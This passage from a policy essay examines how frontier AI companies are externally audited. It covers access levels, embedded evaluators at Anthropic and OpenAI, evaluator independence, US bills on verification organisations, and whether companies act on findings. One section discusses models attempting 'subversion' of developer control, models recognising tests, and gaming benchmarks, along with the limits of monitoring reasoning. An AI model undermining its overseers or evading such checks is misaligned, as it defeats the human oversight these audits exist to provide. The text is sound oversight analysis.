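| AAL-1 | Largely on information from the company, with conclusions mainly about one system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
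| AAL-2 | More on non-public information and less on the company's statements, with a wider look at its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | On few assumptions, with a review of all the relevant systems and processes; at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

An auditor reaches a higher level mainly through deeper access. The paper recommends that auditors see the model's internals, the training process and records of how the company uses its computers, and that they interview staff. In the hacking test, an auditor at AAL-1 might confirm the score of 12 from files the company supplied. An auditor with the computing records might also notice that the staff had run the test four times. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company had not invented the files.

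The paper argues that published information cannot be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Its authors come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, universities and other organisations, and none lists an affiliation with a frontier developer, so the levels describe what auditors and academics would like companies to accept.

### Who gets to look

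In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. The deadlines were added in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

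The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the company needs to have any standards to audit. The list of commitments also doesn't specify a test, passing score or level of access. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and handing them its report of 12 out of 200, even if the auditor never asked which checkpoint the staff had tested.

Anthropic has agreed to much more specific terms with METR, which are described in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material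 and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic had broader redaction rights over the assessment METR published three weeks later, and could remove any non-public information. The company said it had removed material "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion, but they cannot examine the redacted evidence.

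Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Apollo Research. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can access. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods for controlling those models or their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge how far to trust the findings, though they still won't be able to check the findings themselves.

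Apollo Research wants to work inside companies because tests of a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier, and output-based checks have the same limit. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident that METR investigated in August, involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Even a sound cryptographic proof about the released version would not cover those models.

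The letter from the AI Evaluator Forum sets out what evaluators want from such arrangements:

- Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company admits several evaluation organisations and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, and companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests.
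- Companies do not retaliate, and evaluators have funding that will continue even if their findings are unwelcome.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

The letter protects evaluators who choose "reasonable evaluation methods" but doesn't specify which methods are reasonable. It cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms.

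Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how evaluations can go wrong, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

These agreements and proposals cover who gets access and on what terms, and even those terms are unsettled. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) lists seven open questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure, and when to raise an alarm. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. Nobody has agreed on how an evaluator should reach a verdict from the evidence.

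### Checking claims or gathering evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) named four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues. They concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control:

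1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice if it planned subversion.

Evaluators can test a definite claim. A single transcript of an attempt would falsify the third claim, but verifying it is much harder. Suppose evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and find no attempts. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean up to 3,000 attempts if the company's models had completed ten million runs. This calculation also assumes that the evaluators would recognise every attempt they read. The second claim is also hard to verify, because the model may recognise the tests.

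Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued a few days earlier that talk of verifying and auditing came too soon. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident but wrote in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that the model learned to do well on it.

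Cotra thinks evaluators should first produce much more evidence by testing hypotheses about risk in many different ways, as scientists do, and publishing as much of the data as they can. Companies could then copy and test each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could form their own views. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies they assessed.

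A case from May supports both sides. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. The review shows that an evaluator can usefully test a company's stated claim, as Apollo wants. But METR found only that the argument was weak, not whether the conclusion was true. Settling that would have required better evidence, which Cotra is asking for.

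Cotra's objection has little force against narrow claims. "The model solves fewer than 10% of exercises of this kind, with ten minutes for each" is precise enough to verify today. But nobody yet knows how to verify broad claims, such as that a company can keep its models under control.

Publishing the evidence also doesn't remove the need for trust. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, and says that METR did not publish its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation. Without those, others can read METR's evidence but can't repeat the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in how evaluations are done, since Anthropic says the two companies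 are in early discussions about evaluation work.

### How independent the evaluators are

If the public can't see the evidence, it has to trust the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 does too little to earn that trust. People involved in the Forum had pointed Bak-Coleman to the standard after an earlier critical post. It runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals follow takes about one, yet Bak-Coleman found several gaps:

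- **Jobs.** AEF-1 asks whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. The question misses people who have just left the company or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.
- **Competitors.** The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from doing so. OpenAI chose the firm Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over the firm.
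- **Future access.** An evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this.

During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to simultaneous employment on its checklist, because that question doesn't cover job talks. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR revealed more than the question required.

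Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

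*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think the established evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. Others told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

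Under its own rules, the evaluator Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Social ties and loose disclosure rules don't prove that any finding is wrong, and METR's critical review in May is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't control METR's conclusions. Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer, because better disclosure wouldn't solve the problem. A company can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator it dislikes, and the evaluator knows this from the start. Only an outside rule, or a check that doesn't depend on the company's invitation, would remove that power.

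### Laws and bills

American lawmakers have begun to write such rules. Many of their proposals use independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed expert bodies that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list the measures as of October:

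| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit for catastrophic risks, starting in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Lets organisations qualify as IVOs, but doesn't require any company to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Passed in September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
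| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs, and gives companies that pass some support as evidence in civil cases |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | Commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence for IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have federally licensed IVOs audit frontier models twice a year, and would override some state laws |
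| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Would require an assessment of the largest developers every six months |

Of the measures already passed, only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. It requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but does not name an authority to approve them. Many of the measures acknowledge that standards for assessing AI systems do not yet exist, and refer to whatever guidance is available. The FRONTIER AI Act would ask the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop such standards.

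Passing an audit can have legal consequences before anyone has agreed what the audit should show. In Connecticut, a company could use a favourable assessment in court. An assessment based on a month-old checkpoint would then help the company against the people the law was meant to protect. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour.

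Kalkar and colleagues propose rules that resemble the specification for the hacking test. An IVO would record its plan before testing and document every later change. Its finding would apply only to the version and conditions it had tested, and a new version would need a new assessment. If a company withheld information, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company would gain nothing by refusing. An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the result and its limits. Readers would still have to trust the IVO, but they would know that someone could remove its licence.

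### Whether companies act on findings

An independent and correct evaluation can still make no difference. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November, looked at how companies had responded to 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 findings that the study could track, but only one case led to binding action.

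The 86% probably overstates how often companies ignored a finding. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific fix and credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would count as not responding. Outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so evaluators often have to take the company's word on whether their work had any effect.

### Why there is still no agreed method

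People involved in these cases explain the lack of agreement in several ways. I think immature measurement and conflicting incentives explain the most, though they explain different parts of the problem.

Measurement is the main obstacle to validity. For example, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was treated. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Even parties with no conflict of interest could not settle on a method in these conditions.

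Incentives are a better explanation than immature measurement for why the agreements leave out checks on model identity and run integrity, because some methods for these checks already work. Hashing a specification and asking a model five simple questions both take little time or money. The incentive explanation also fits the Delphi survey, in which developers and auditors did not support pre-run checks that outsiders could verify. The White House accord, which companies joined voluntarily, includes none. Another, more innocent explanation is that several of these tools are only months old and the negotiators may not know about them.

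Little evidence is public because developers want to protect confidential information. Anthropic's redactions in November are the clearest example. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks from evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But confidentiality can't explain the resistance to publishing hashes, because a hash doesn't reveal the contents of the file it was computed from.

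Staffing is a bigger constraint than computing. Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months to study one type of risk at one company, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small. Money is less scarce, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator, which secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Academics and campaign groups have far less money, so expensive methods would leave them dependent on other people's verdicts.

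Distrust of evaluators makes it harder to accept a verdict from someone inside a company, as the objections from Gyges and some White House officials show. It ought to make people more interested in checks that need less trust, such as the enclave in the Gemini trial, but none of the autumn agreements followed that example. The companies don't present a united position either; a White House official told Curi that they "haven't agreed on anything".

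Rivalry between states blocks a worldwide method. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models, but Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely because the competition is so fierce. Hardware checks would also be difficult because a government might not trust chips made in a rival country. This rivalry doesn't explain why American companies, evaluators and regulators can't agree among themselves.

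Rapid change mainly affects tests and thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, but the Illinois audits will be annual and won't start until 2028. By then, the 200 hacking exercises may be too easy to distinguish between models. Rules about procedure would last longer. A requirement to fix the number of runs in advance, or to publish a fingerprint of the model, would make as much sense for a model released in 2028 as for one released today.
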